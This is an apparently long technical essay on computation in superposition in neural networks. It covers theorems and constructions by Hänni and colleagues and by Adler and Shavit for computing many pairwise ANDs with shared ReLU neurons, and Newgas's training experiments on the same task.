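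The values 0.2 and 0.04 are averages over the random connections, and a particular layer deviates from them. With 40 neurons in the group, a readout that averages 0.2 has a standard deviation of about 0.06. There are 485,100 ways to choose a pair and an outsider, so in a typical layer of 1,000 neurons, about twenty of these readouts reach 0.5 or more, which makes a false AND hard to tell from a true one. With 2,000 neurons, the expected number falls to about 0.005, and 2,000 is still well below the 4,950 neurons that dedicated AND gates would need. The proof by Hänni and colleagues bounds these deviations for all pairs and all permitted inputs at once.

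Choosing p involves a tradeoff. With 1,000 neurons and p = 0.1, the readout for a pair with one active member averages only 0.1. But each group has about ten neurons instead of 40, so the readouts vary more, and there is roughly a one in five chance that at least one pair has no neuron in common.

The same neurons can also compute larger conjunctions. *Computation in Superposition*, an unsigned set of mathematical notes, computes the AND of three features by adding the averages for the three pairs and subtracting the average over the neurons that connect to all three features. When all three are active, each pair's average is about 1 and the subtracted average is 2, which leaves about 1. When only two are active, that pair's average and the subtracted average are both 1, so they cancel. Later work by Apollo Research extends the framework from logic gates to whole small networks.

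### What a readout has to achieve

Hänni and colleagues call their strict standard ε-linear representation. In symbols, it requires a readout r such that

|r·a(x) − f(x)| < ε

for every permitted input x. Here a(x) is the layer's activation vector, with a constant entry that allows the readout a bias, and f(x) is the correct value, 0 or 1.

For an AND, the standard means something only if ε is below 1/4, because a linear readout can get within 1/4 without any neurons. The readout (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1/4 gives −1/4, 1/4 and 3/4 when neither, one or both features are active, and the correct values are 0, 0 and 1. No other linear readout of the two features does better. Any linear readout's values on "neither" and "both" add up to the same total as its values on the two inputs with one active feature, but the correct totals are 1 and 0. The four errors have to make up this difference of 1, so at least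 one of them is 1/4 or larger. The shared layer's average of 0.2 for a pair with one active member is a modest improvement on 1/4. It improves more on the other 4,753 false pairs, where it averages 0.04 and the readout without neurons is still off by 1/4.

Features that meet the strict standard are easy to combine. If y₁ and y₂ are readouts of two features, each within ε of the correct value, then ReLU(y₁ + y₂ − 1) is within 2ε of their AND.

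Features that are merely linearly separable are harder to combine. Suppose a readout lies anywhere between 0.01 and 1 for a present feature and between −1 and 0 for an absent one. Two present features may then have readouts that add up to only 0.02, while a present feature at 1 and an absent one at −0.5 add up to 0.5. No threshold on the sum can separate "both" from "only one". The neurons in the universal AND construction count active inputs, which requires each active feature to contribute about 1 and each inactive one about 0, so they fail on such features.

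The proof by Hänni and colleagues does not establish their stronger claim that sometimes no ReLU layer can make the AND separable. It uses a square of points (x₁, x₂) in which each feature is present when its own coordinate is positive. Both features are present exactly when the smaller coordinate is positive, and three neurons can compute that coordinate as ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The proof does show that no layer with finite weights can bring the readout close to 0 or 1 on every input, because a tiny change in one coordinate would have to make the output jump. The AND can therefore be separable, but its margin is as thin as that of the original features, and it is no easier to use in further sums.

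### How the width grows

The theorem applies when each of the m input features has its own input to the layer and at most s features are active at once. For fixed s and error tolerance ε, and for large enough m, some layer with a width of order (log m)⁸/ε² computes the AND of every pair of features to within ε. This growth is polylogarithmic, which is eventually very slow. Squaring the number of features multiplies (log m)⁸ by 256, while the number of pairs grows from about m²/2 to about m⁴/2.

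The proof sets p to (log m)²/√d, so the average group has dp² = (log m)⁴ neurons. As m grows, the chance that any one group is far from the average size falls faster than any power of 1/m. There are only about m²/2 groups, so with high probability all of them are close to average. The same argument covers the neurons that a group shares with an outsider. The error is then of order s²p for a pair with one active member and s³p² for a pair with none, and both shrink as the layer widens.

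The inputs may also be in superposition, as they would be in the middle of a real network. The theorem then gives a width of about √m/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, provided that the designers can choose the feature directions. The paper's abstract instead gives a width of about m^(2/3). Hänni and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the 2/3 power follows from counting the noise in the simplest version of the construction.

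Suppose the features enter as nearly perpendicular directions in a space of d dimensions. To count its active inputs, a neuron now needs a weight vector that is the sum of the directions of the features it connects to. An inactive feature no longer contributes exactly 0, but an error of about 1/√d with a random sign for each active feature. In a neuron that connects to pm features, these errors add up to about √(pm/d). But p cannot fall much below 1/√d, or most pairs would have no neurons in common. With p = 1/√d, the noise is √(m/d^(3/2)), which stays below 1 only if d is larger than m^(2/3).

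With a million features, m^(2/3) is 10,000. At that width, a neuron connects to 10,000 features, each contributing an error of about 0.01, and the total error is about 1, as large as the signal. At a width of √m = 1,000, the same calculation gives a total error of about 5.6. According to the proof sketch, tracking the errors carefully brings the width down to √m, but the sketch omits the steps. The safer figure is therefore m^(2/3), which also appears in the theorem on deep circuits. Both widths are far smaller than the number of pairs, although lower bounds by Adler and Shavit limit how small a network can be if it must be able to compute any chosen list of ANDs.

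A real layer is unlikely to need the AND of every pair of features. Hänni and colleagues describe a targeted version that computes ANDs only for a chosen list of pairs, about as many as there are features. It assigns each pair a small random set of neurons and connects both features in the pair to that set.

### When more features are active

The theorem holds the number of active features fixed while the layer grows. In a layer of fixed size, every additional active feature raises the readouts. The table gives the average readouts for the example with 100 features and p = 0.2.

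| Active features | Both members active | One member active | Neither active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.11 |

With six active features, a false AND with one active member averages 1.0, the same as a true AND when only its own two features are active. With ten, even a pair with no active member averages more than 1, so no fixed threshold works across these inputs. Part of the problem is that readouts generally rise as more features become active, while pairs with both members active still average 0.8 more than pairs with one. Subtracting an estimate of the number of active features from the readout could correct some of this. The simple fix is to make p much smaller than one divided by the number of active features, but then each pair shares fewer neurons and the layer has to be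 wider.

*Computation in Superposition* checks whether both requirements can hold at sizes taken from Anthropic's work on a small language model: about 4,000 features, 500 neurons, and 10 to 20 features active at once. Low interference requires p to be well below 0.05 to 0.1, but p must be above about 0.18 for every pair to share at least one neuron, so no value meets both requirements. At p = 0.03, only 36 percent of pairs share a neuron, and most of those share just one. That neuron connects to about 120 features and fires for any of the 7,140 pairs among them, so without other neurons to average over, its output is weak evidence that any particular pair is active.

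This calculation rules out the complete universal AND at those sizes, but not the targeted version or a trained layer that computes a modest number of ANDs with better-than-random weights.

### The size of the gain

Shi and colleagues point out that the theorem by itself gives no practical estimate of the width. At a million features, (log₂ m)⁸ is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰, a twentieth of the 5 × 10¹¹ neurons needed to give each pair of features its own. But the bound also contains the factor 1/ε² and an unstated constant. With ε = 0.1, the factor is 100 and the width becomes 2.5 × 10¹², five times as many neurons as one per pair, even if the constant is 1. The theorem doesn't fix the base of the logarithm either. Natural logarithms would make the result about 19 times smaller, but the constant would have to be 19 times larger to compensate. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee that a million features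 need fewer neurons than one per pair.

The bound is much larger than the construction needs. For 100 features, (log₂ m)⁸ is about 3.8 million, yet the example mostly works with 1,000 neurons and works reliably with 2,000. The proof has to cover all large sizes at once, and it uses generous powers of the logarithm because they don't change its conclusion.

One can also calculate the width needed for a million features directly. Suppose that exactly two features are active, p is 0.2 and a readout of one half or more counts as a yes. By a standard bound on rare deviations, a random layer of 6,000 neurons has less than a one in a thousand chance of computing any AND incorrectly on any such input. More active features would require a wider layer. With ten, p would have to be nearer 0.02, and about 70,000 neurons would be needed for every pair of features to share even one neuron, with more needed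 for steady readouts. Even so, the construction can save neurons at sizes where the theorem gives no guarantee.

The comparison with 4,950 dedicated neurons, or with 5 × 10¹¹, also assumes that every AND is useful to the network. If only 800 of the 4,950 ANDs affect the loss, a layer of 1,000 neurons can compute each of those exactly in its own neuron, and sharing neurons would only add interference.

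### When the gain lowers the loss

Training reduces the loss rather than maximizing the number of ANDs that a readout can recover, and for some losses the construction has no advantage. In the earlier example with 100 features and 1,000 neurons, suppose that every pair of active features is equally likely and that the loss is the sum of the squared errors over all 4,950 ANDs. A network that always outputs 0 has a loss of 1, because it is wrong only about the single true AND. The averaged readouts get that AND right, but their small errors on the 4,949 false ones add up to a loss of about 21.

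A better linear readout cannot make sharing neurons beneficial here. The readouts form a table with one row for each AND and one column for each input. The correct table has 1s on its diagonal and 0s everywhere else. With 1,000 neurons and a constant, every row must be a weighted sum of the same 1,001 rows. By a standard theorem of linear algebra, the best such table has a total squared error of 4,950 − 1,001 = 3,949, or 0.798 per input. A layer that dedicates its 1,000 neurons to 1,000 of the ANDs and outputs 0 for the rest also has a loss of 0.798. On these inputs, dedicated neurons therefore do as well as any shared arrangement, so training would gain no computational benefit from sharing.

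If the loss adds up the fourth powers of the errors instead, large errors dominate and the ranking reverses, even though the weights into the neurons are unchanged. The dedicated layer has a loss of about 0.7, even if it gives the best constant answer for the ANDs it does not compute. The shared layer, with all of its readouts halved, has a loss of about 0.1.

A deep network's loss does not measure the error on each AND separately, so neither calculation applies directly. Later layers might remove small errors, as a ReLU with a suitable threshold does. But using a separate ReLU to remove the errors from each AND would take as many neurons as computing all the ANDs separately. The benefit is more plausible when a later layer needs only a few combinations of the ANDs, or when a large error on one AND does much more damage than small errors on many.

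### From possibility to adaptation

Hänni and colleagues' existence proof answers the objection that shared neurons are too noisy to compute many functions at once. If they had instead proved that interference always ruins the computation, training could not have favoured sharing as a way to compute more functions, and the adaptive account would have had to rest on storage alone.

The proof adds little support beyond that, since it would hold just as well if the incidental account were true. Learning such a network is also harder than designing one. The designers know all the connections when they write down the readouts, while a trained network has to learn both together from examples and might find a quite different solution. *Compressed Computation* notes that constructions of this kind generally rely on sparse weights, and reports dense circuits in a toy model of the same task. Hänni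 and colleagues warn that real features may not be binary or sparse, and that their way of looking at computation could be "thoroughly confused".

The theory suggests that sharing neurons is most likely to help computation in layers where few features are active at once, later layers use more functions than there are neurons, and the loss penalises a few large errors more than many small ones. If sharing is just as common in layers without these conditions, computation is probably not the reason for it.

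Because the recipe sets every connection into the neurons at random, a layer can support these ANDs even if training never adjusted those weights for that purpose. Only the readouts have to depend on which ANDs the network needs. This makes it harder to infer, from the fact that a layer supports these ANDs, that training shaped its input weights to compute them.

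## Theory: what computing with shared neurons costs

The connections into the neurons of the universal AND construction can be random, but its readouts are weights too. If later layers use particular ANDs in particular places, the network must store which AND goes where. Adler and Shavit use this requirement to derive a lower limit on the size of any network that computes with shared neurons.

### Counting the possible tasks

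Their argument is about a network with a fixed architecture, so the weights alone determine what it computes. Each task is an ordered list of m′ ANDs, each taking two of the m input features. The order matters because each output must compute the AND at the same position in the list. Any two different lists give different outputs on some input, so each list needs its own setting of the weights. Weights stored in b bits have at most 2ᵇ settings, so b must be at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of lists.

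Even if the m′ pairs are known in advance, they can appear in m′! orders. Specifying the order takes log₂(m′!) bits, which grows like m′ log m′ and is about 18.5 million for a million ANDs.

Adler and Shavit present the proof as a message between two people. Alice picks a list and sends Bob only the network's weights. Bob runs the network on every input and works out the list from the outputs. If the weights took fewer bits than it takes to specify a list, Alice could compress arbitrary messages, which is impossible. The proof holds for any activation function and any pattern of connections, whether or not the inputs and outputs are in superposition.

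Real networks make mistakes, so Adler and Shavit also allow the network to be wrong on a fraction ε < 1/2 of the inputs. Most pairs of active features match no AND on a short list, so a network that always outputs 0 would nearly always be right without any weights. Adler and Shavit therefore use only m′ inputs, each of which makes exactly one listed AND true. They also keep only lists that differ from one another on more than a fraction 2ε of these inputs, like codewords in an error-correcting code, so that a network with errors is still closer to its own list than to any other. Enough lists remain for the bound to keep its form. With errors on 10 percent of the inputs, a million ANDs still need about 14.5 million bits.

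Converting the bound from bits to neurons requires fixing the network's depth and the precision of its weights. A layer of n neurons that receives input from n others has n² weights, so n² must be at least proportional to m′ log m′, which means n must be at least proportional to √(m′ log m′). Conversely, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n functions of this kind. Extra depth or precision lowers the required width because more layers or finer weights can store the same information with fewer neurons per layer. Ten layers of 16-bit weights can hold 18.5 million bits at a width of 340, though such a network may not be able to do the computation.

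### The gap between storing and computing

Storing the same outputs takes far fewer dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The table ignores constant factors and uses natural logarithms, so it compares growth rates rather than exact requirements.

| Outputs | Dimensions to store them | Neurons to compute them | Dedicated neurons |
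|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 83 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 14 | 3,700 | 1 million |
| 1 billion | 21 | 144,000 | 1 billion |

Going from a million outputs to a billion adds seven to the number of dimensions needed to store them and multiplies the number of neurons needed to compute them by almost 40.

The figure of 14 dimensions understates what storage requires. If the feature directions are random and no two may overlap by more than one half, a million of them need about 220 dimensions. Shi and colleagues also report that a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features to read back every combination of them. With 20 active features, the same rough estimate gives 20² × 14, or about 5,500 dimensions, which is more than the 3,700 neurons in the table. Storing features therefore takes far fewer dimensions than computing with them only when very few are active,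 or when something more powerful than a linear readout recovers them.

### A construction close to the limit

Adler and Shavit also show how to build networks that come close to their lower bound. Their theorems give a width of order √m′ · log m′, slightly more than the √(m′ log m′) in the paper's abstract. For a million outputs, this is about 13,800 neurons, again ignoring constants.

The basic design works like the targeted version of the universal AND construction. It connects both inputs of each AND to a random set of neurons, here about log m′ of them. The whole set, called the AND's channel, fires only if both inputs are active. The next weights average over each channel and mix the averages into a new random code for the following layer. Multiplying the large matrices together in advance means the finished network doesn't need a separate neuron for each of the m′ values.

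With a million ANDs, each channel has about 14 neurons and each neuron belongs to about 1,000 channels. Suppose two inputs are active, no AND on the list combines them, and each appears in 31 other ANDs. Each input then connects to about 430 neurons, and the two sets share about 13 neurons by chance. These neurons fire even though no listed AND is true. The readout averages only 0.03 for an AND that takes one of the active inputs and about 0.001 for an unrelated AND.

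Each neuron in the new code adds up about 1,000 readouts, so these small errors total about 1, the same size as a true signal. Doubling the width to about 28,000 neurons reduces the average error to 0.12. A thresholding step, which Adler and Shavit build from two ReLU layers, then turns everything below 1/4 into exactly 0 and everything above 3/4 into exactly 1. The constant that the table ignores is therefore at least 2 in this example, and the layer still has far fewer than a million neurons.

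Channels work badly for inputs that appear in many ANDs, since an input that appeared in 1,000 of them would connect to more than half of the layer. For inputs that appear in more than m′^(1/4) ANDs, Adler and Shavit switch to a random code that doesn't depend on which inputs each one is paired with, as in the universal AND construction. ANDs that combine a common input with a rare one need extra mechanisms, including a neuron that shuts down part of the layer when two very common inputs are active.

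That neuron works only if at most two inputs are active. To allow v active inputs, Adler and Shavit run many copies of the network, which multiplies the width by a factor of order v2ᵛ log m. With three active inputs and a million outputs, the guaranteed width is already several million neurons, more than dedicated neurons would need. Most other parts of the construction tolerate any fixed number of active inputs, so tasks without very common inputs don't need this extra width. Still, some limit on the number of active inputs seems unavoidable. If a single layer much narrower than m′/log m′ could compute such lists on every possible input, it would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, a standard assumption in complexity theory.

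### Why the all-pairs task escapes the bound

The universal AND task does not contradict the lower bound, even though Hänni and colleagues prove that a width growing only as a power of log m is sufficient for it when each feature has its own input. Adler and Shavit's bound applies to an architecture that can compute every task in a large family, depending on its weights, and they state that it sets no minimum for any particular function. Computing the AND of every pair, in a fixed order, is one function, and a designer can build it into the architecture without using any weights to specify which function to compute.

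About 1,415 features form a million pairs. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, there is only one way to choose all million pairs, so specifying that choice takes 0 bits. Specifying a choice of half a million pairs takes about a million bits if order doesn't matter and about 9.7 million if it does. When order doesn't matter and errors are allowed, Adler and Shavit prove only that the number of bits must grow in proportion to m′, and only for lists that contain at most half of all pairs. They acknowledge their reliance on ordered outputs as a limitation.

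The order of the neurons in a real network doesn't matter in itself, because you can shuffle them and rearrange the next layer's weights to match. But each AND still has to reach the later computation that uses it. Recording these connections takes as much information as recording an order if a million ANDs have a million different uses, but much less if later layers use only a few sums over large groups of ANDs.

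The useful ANDs may also follow a pattern. The bound holds for almost all lists in the family, but a list that follows a simple rule can have a short description. Adler and Shavit suggest that their method might extend to language models, by counting the different functions that an architecture learns from differently shuffled versions of the same text, but they don't attempt to prove it. For a trained network, the bound is therefore best read as an estimate of how many unrelated functions its weights could specify, not how many the network computes.

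### From single ANDs to small networks

Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, consider computations larger than a single AND. They study a large network that contains many small networks, or circuits, and runs only a few of them on any input. They correct an earlier sketch of the idea from Apollo Research, which had miscalculated how errors spread through several layers. In the original construction, the errors grow uncontrollably. The main conclusion still holds: the number of circuits that fit grows with the large network's parameter count instead of its neuron count.

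The arithmetic resembles that for ANDs. A circuit with d neurons per layer has about d² weights between consecutive layers, and a large network of width D has about D². The large network therefore has enough weights for about (D/d)² circuits, before accounting for logarithmic factors and the number of circuits active at once. If each circuit had its own neurons, only D/d would fit. With D = 10,000 and d = 10, the network has enough weights for about a million circuits but could fit only 1,000 with dedicated neurons.

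Several neurons of the large network represent each neuron of a circuit, so that averaging over them removes much of the interference. According to *Circuits in Superposition 2*, the main remaining error comes from signals leaking from active circuits into inactive ones. An inactive circuit should receive and output nothing, but if it receives a small stray signal, it can process that signal and pass the result to the next layer, where it disturbs other circuits. The construction works only if each circuit uses a small fraction of the large network's neurons, and Linsefors expects roughly the same of any scheme that computes in superposition over several layers.

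*Rotations in Superposition*, a follow-up, assumes in its error calculations that no two circuits share more than one neuron. Under this assumption, a layer of 1,000 neurons can hold at most 7,568 circuits of 12 neurons each, compared with 83 if each circuit has its own neurons. This is because the layer contains 499,500 pairs of neurons, each circuit uses 66 pairs, and no pair can belong to two circuits. If each circuit uses 24 neurons, for more reliable averages, the maximum falls to 1,809. The maximum still grows with the square of the layer's width, but it falls sharply as each circuit uses more neurons.

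### Errors that grow with depth

Depth causes the same problem for logic gates. An AND of two readouts can double their error, so an error of 0.01 can grow to 0.32 after five layers, which is worse than the error of 1/4 that a linear readout achieves without any neurons. Hänni and colleagues warn that simply stacking AND layers may make errors grow exponentially.

Their remedy is a correction layer after each AND layer. A separate ReLU for each feature would take too many neurons, so the correction layer works on the shared neurons. It represents each feature as a random pattern of +1 and −1 over about √(d/s) neurons, where d is the width and s the maximum number of active features. Since few features are active, nearly every neuron should hold a small whole number, usually 0. A staircase-shaped function built from eight ReLUs then rounds each value to the nearest whole number between −2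 and 2, which removes any error smaller than 1/3. Rounding fails if the errors on one neuron add up to more than 1/3, or if three or more active features overlap there and push the correct sum outside that range.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, such a layer with one active feature tolerates input errors of up to d^(1/4)/√m and returns errors of about 1/√d. At a width of 10,000 and with 100,000 features, it can reduce errors from about 0.03 to 0.01. With a million features, the tolerated and returned errors are both about 0.01, so the layer no longer reduces the error. This is why, in the theorem for deep circuits, a network of width d can imitate circuits with only about d^1.5 features per layer. Hänni and colleagues put the information-theoretic limit at about d².

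The network needs two layers for every layer of the circuit, and the circuit's depth can be any polynomial in its width. The theorem allows the network to fail on a negligible fraction of inputs. Hänni and colleagues only sketch the proof, although an appendix covers the correction layer in more detail. They cite only weak evidence that a language model corrects errors in a similar way.

Adler and Shavit avoid the build-up by restoring exact values of 0 and 1 before the next computation. Because their connections are random, a few draws will fail, so they test a layer on every pair of active inputs and redraw it if any output is wrong. They can then chain any number of layers. Gradient descent includes no such test, although the loss penalises errors that reach the output. A deep network that computes with shared neurons has to learn the correction as well as the ANDs, and some of its neurons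 must correct errors instead of computing anything new.

### Which resource is scarce

The gap between how many features a network can store and how many it can compute is a reason to take a computing benefit seriously. By the table's rough accounting, a layer of 1,000 neurons can compute about 88,000 unrelated functions. A random code with overlaps below one half can store more than 10²⁶ features in the same number of dimensions. A network has to compute any feature that isn't already in its input before it can store it, so it will run out of neurons for computing long before it runs out of directions for storage, at least while few features are active. If something forces networks to use neurons sparingly, it may well be the limit on computing.

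However, gradient descent responds to small changes in the loss, even when the network is far from its limits. A layer with 1,000 dimensions may benefit from sharing as soon as it has 1,001 features to store or 1,001 functions to compute. If it must carry 2,000 features, sharing can help storage a lot, even though the layer has room for vastly more. The difference in capacity makes computing the likelier constraint in a layer whose functions greatly outnumber its features, but storage can still matter in other layers.

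Sharing also saves only neurons. Suppose a network has a million inputs and computes a million pairwise ANDs, each with a dedicated neuron. Naming a gate's two inputs takes about 40 bits, so the whole list takes about 40 million. The counting argument, applied to arbitrary ordered lists of a million pairs, gives a minimum of about 38.9 million bits. Dedicated gates are therefore already within 3 percent of the shortest possible description, and sharing neurons can hardly improve on that. Sharing may even require more connections. Adler and Shavit's construction uses on the order of m′ log² m′ parameters, or about 190 million here without constants, while the dedicated gates use 3 million, counting two weights and a bias each.

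Whether this matters depends on what is fixed. In an ordinary dense layer, the designers choose the number of neurons before training, and every neuron has a weight for every neuron in the previous layer. A layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs has a million weights, but if each neuron computed a single AND of two inputs, the layer would use only 2,000 of them. Training cannot exchange the other 998,000 for more neurons, but sharing can put them to use. The computing benefit here can be large, even though a much wider network with sparse connections could do the same work without sharing. Sharing also saves weights if the alternative has to be dense, since a dense layer with a million inputs and a million neurons would have 10¹² weights.

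Computation therefore adds most support to the adaptive account in networks with narrow, dense layers and little pressure to limit the number of nonzero weights. It adds little where neurons are easy to add but connections must be kept few. Experimenters could test this by widening a layer while holding the number of nonzero weights constant, or by adding a penalty for every nonzero weight. If features share neurons because sharing helps the network compute, both changes should shift the network towards dedicated neurons.

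## Untrained networks that already contain the conjunctions

Adler and Shavit's layers and the universal AND construction have random connections, but a designer still chooses the number of connections and sets the weights and biases. Hänni and colleagues prove that an untrained one-layer ReLU network can compute the ANDs without this design. If the network is wide enough and its weights are independent random draws from a normal distribution, a common starting point for training, some readout recovers the AND of every pair of features. A trained network's ability to compute with shared neurons is therefore weak evidence about why its neurons serve several features.

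### Reading an AND from random weights

In the theorem, each neuron has a bias of 0 and a random weight with mean 0 for every feature. To read AND(x₁, x₂), Hänni and colleagues use only the signs of each neuron's weights for x₁ and x₂. A neuron gets a readout weight of +η if the two signs agree and −η if they differ. The constant η is the same for all neurons and is chosen so that the readout averages 1 when the AND is true.

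Suppose that only x₁ and x₂ are active and that the weights have a variance of 1. When a neuron's two weights have the same sign, they reinforce each other. Half of these neurons have two positive weights and output 1.60 on average, and the other half have two negative weights and output 0, so the group averages 0.80. When the signs differ, the weights partly cancel, and the average output is only 0.33. The gap of 0.47 shows that both features are active. If either feature is inactive, its weight has no effect on any neuron's output, so both groups have the same average and the readout averages 0, whichever other features are active.

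The idea comes from neurons that square their input, where the algebra is simpler. The square of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … contains the term 2w₁w₂x₁x₂, and for yes-or-no features x₁x₂ is the AND. If the readout multiplies each neuron's output by w₁w₂ and averages over the neurons, this term remains and the others average to 0. The bend in a ReLU also makes the effect of one feature depend on the other.

These are averages, and a real layer deviates from them. With 1,000 neurons and two active features, the readout of a false AND is typically about 0.14 away from 0. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the width, so halving it takes four times as many neurons. This is why the theorem requires a width of order 1/ε², apart from powers of log m, so the required width hardly depends on the number of features.

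The number of active features matters more. At 1,000 neurons, the typical error rises to about 0.23 with three active features and 0.85 with ten, roughly in proportion to the number active. In the formal statement of the theorem, the error grows only with the square root of that number, apparently because the statement leaves out that the signal also weakens. A readout that returns 1 for a true AND when two features are active returns only about 0.72 with three and 0.36 with ten. The proof therefore assumes that all inputs have nearly the same length, which with separate input lines means nearly the same number of active features. Hänni and colleagues drop this assumption by using three layers instead of one, because the extra layers even out the lengths.

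Hänni and colleagues offer the theorem as evidence that networks could learn such computations from an ordinary initialization. That seems right, since training would only have to find the readouts, and fitting a readout to fixed neurons under a squared loss is linear regression, which has no bad local minima. They also take the theorem as a warning that a researcher may detect a concept in a network's activations even if no later layer uses it.

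### What training finds

A mathematician can write down the sign readout from the weights. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas instead trained both layers on the universal AND task to see which solution gradient descent would reach. The networks usually had 100 inputs and 1,000 ReLU neurons, with exactly three randomly chosen inputs active at a time. A linear readout layer estimated the ANDs. It had one output for every ordered pair of inputs, which required about 10 million weights, a hundred times as many as the first layer. Newgas made the readout this large so that neurons, not weights, would be scarce, and treats it as a stand-in for later layers that need many of the ANDs.

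With three active inputs, 3 of the 4,950 ANDs are true, 291 pairs have one active member and 4,656 have none. An ordinary average would consist almost entirely of errors on false ANDs, so Newgas reweighted the loss to give the three groups equal influence. An error on a true AND then counts 97 times as much as the same error on a pair with one active member, and 1,552 times as much as on a pair with none. Newgas also used weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

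In the resulting first layer, each neuron's 100 input weights took only two values, a positive u and a negative l, arranged in no discernible pattern. Newgas gives representative values of u = 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and l = −0.25 for the rest, so a neuron's weights average close to zero. Every neuron is connected to every input, whereas in the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues each neuron is connected to only a small share of them.

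For any two inputs v₁ and v₂, the neurons fall into four classes according to their weights for the pair. The table gives the output of each class with a bias of 0.05, ignoring the other active inputs.

| Active inputs | A (u, u) | B1 (u, l) | B2 (l, u) | C (l, l) | 4(A − B1 − B2 + C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| v₁ only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v₂ only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
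| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The readout adds the classes whose two weights have the same sign and subtracts those whose weights differ in sign. Hänni and colleagues use this rule for random weights. Class A contains about 56 percent of the neurons and class C only 6 percent, so each neuron in C gets a much larger readout weight.

The remaining active inputs add interference. When exactly three inputs are active, a neuron outputs 0.35 if it has the weight u for all three, and 0 otherwise. If v₁ and v₂ are both active, only class A can fire, and 75 percent of it does. If v₁ is active without v₂, 56 percent of A and 56 percent of B1 fire, and their contributions cancel in the readout. If neither is active, 42 percent of every class fires, and the contributions again cancel. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, chance differences between the classes leave a typical error of about 0.11 on pairs with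 no active member, 0.06 on pairs with one, and 0.02 on true ANDs. These figures assume that the factor of 4 is reduced to 3.8 to compensate for the interference.

The theorem guarantees more than a low average error, because it limits the error on every AND and every permitted input. By the same estimate, about one input in 60 would still produce a false AND with a readout of one half or more. But an average can sometimes be the stricter standard. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that read ANDs from a random code, with a separate threshold unit for each AND. When very few of the features are active, making the expected number of wrong outputs vanish takes twice as many dimensions as making every output correct with high probability. This is because the ANDs share features, so a rare unlucky draw can make many of them wrong at once and keep the average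 up.

### How much the trained weights gain

Newgas compares the learned, dense circuit with the sparse construction by estimating the variance of their readouts. With s active inputs and d neurons, the variance is of order s²/d for the dense circuit and s/(√d log² m) for the sparse one, so the dense circuit is less noisy when s is small compared with √d/log² m. Each neuron in the dense circuit picks up noise from all the active inputs, but the readout can average over the whole layer instead of a small group of neurons. Newgas acknowledges that the estimate is rough. For example, it treats the ReLU as multiplying the variance by a constant.

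The estimate also doesn't establish which circuit is better at the size of the experiment, where √d/log² m is about 1.5, less than the three active inputs. A direct calculation favours the dense circuit. A sparse layer with a connection probability of 0.2 gives an average readout of 0.4 on pairs with one active member, a systematic error that the variance doesn't include. On the reweighted loss, the mean squared error is about 0.02 for this sparse layer, even after rescaling its readouts, and about 0.005 for the dense circuit.

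A layer of mostly dedicated neurons does worse than either. It could use 900 neurons to compute one AND each and the other 100 to pass on the inputs, so that the readout can estimate the remaining ANDs linearly. Its error would be about 0.045. At this width and with this loss, sharing neurons therefore helps the layer compute.

Newgas then froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, whose weights formed a similar pattern. Training the first layer as well produces the two-valued weights and lowers the loss, but only by a factor that stays constant as the layer widens. That improvement may still be useful at a fixed width. With bell-curve weights and the simple sign readout, the same kind of calculation gives an error of about 0.036, seven times that of the two-valued circuit. A fitted readout would narrow the gap, but even without one, the untrained neurons do better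 than the dedicated layer.

Newgas doubts that such clean two-valued weights would appear outside a toy model, and suggests another interpretation of the results. If sparse yes-or-no features lie in superposition along sufficiently random directions, a readout can approximate any yes-or-no function of them.

When ten or more inputs were active, training often found a poorer solution, especially in layers with no more neurons than inputs. Some networks computed no AND and learned to output roughly 0.4(vᵢ + vⱼ), the multiple of vᵢ + vⱼ that minimizes the reweighted loss. In others, the first layer stayed at its starting values and only the readout learned, which made them in effect the same as the frozen-layer control.

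### Sharing with a neuron to spare for every AND

With 100 inputs, a layer of 4,950 neurons has enough for each pair's AND to get its own, so a shortage of neurons can't explain sharing. Newgas trained networks of that size and larger, and they still used the same dense circuit, in which every neuron contributes to every output.

Averaging over many neurons can explain why a shared circuit spreads over all the available neurons, but not why the network would use a shared circuit rather than a dedicated one. Widening the layer from 1,000 to 4,950 neurons reduces the shared circuit's error on pairs with no active member from about 0.11 to 0.05, but 4,950 dedicated gates would make no error. Averaging here only reduces noise that comes from sharing. If the neurons were unreliable for some other reason, averaging could be an advantage of the shared circuit, because a dedicated gate has no other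 neurons to average over.

Weight decay gives a better explanation. It penalises squared weights, so many small weights incur a smaller penalty than a few large ones. Suppose the penalty covers both layers and training balances the weights between them to keep it low. With Newgas's representative values, the squared weights then add up to about 6,100 for the shared circuit, whatever its width, and 19,800 for the dedicated gates. If weight decay is strong enough, this difference would outweigh the shared circuit's errors on the task. Newgas also regards weight decay as a reason to expect dense circuits.

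The starting weights may matter just as much. Each neuron starts training with weights on all 100 inputs and would have to lose 98 of those weights to become a dedicated gate. Gradient descent might never remove that many, even without weight decay. Two experiments that Newgas does not report could separate these explanations. One would train 4,950 neurons from random weights without weight decay. The other would start from dedicated gates, train with weight decay, and check whether they remain dedicated gates.

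Both explanations belong to the incidental account, since neither depends on sharing being better for the task. Training produces the same kind of circuit with 1,000 neurons, where sharing has a benefit, as with 4,950, where it has none. Whatever causes the sharing at 4,950 neurons probably also operates at 1,000, and the benefit may not be the cause there.

### Readable, used and improved functions

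Three claims about an AND in a trained network are easy to confuse. The AND is readable if some readout can recover it from the activations. Later layers use it if they read it and the network's output depends on it. Training has improved it if it is easier to read than it was before training.

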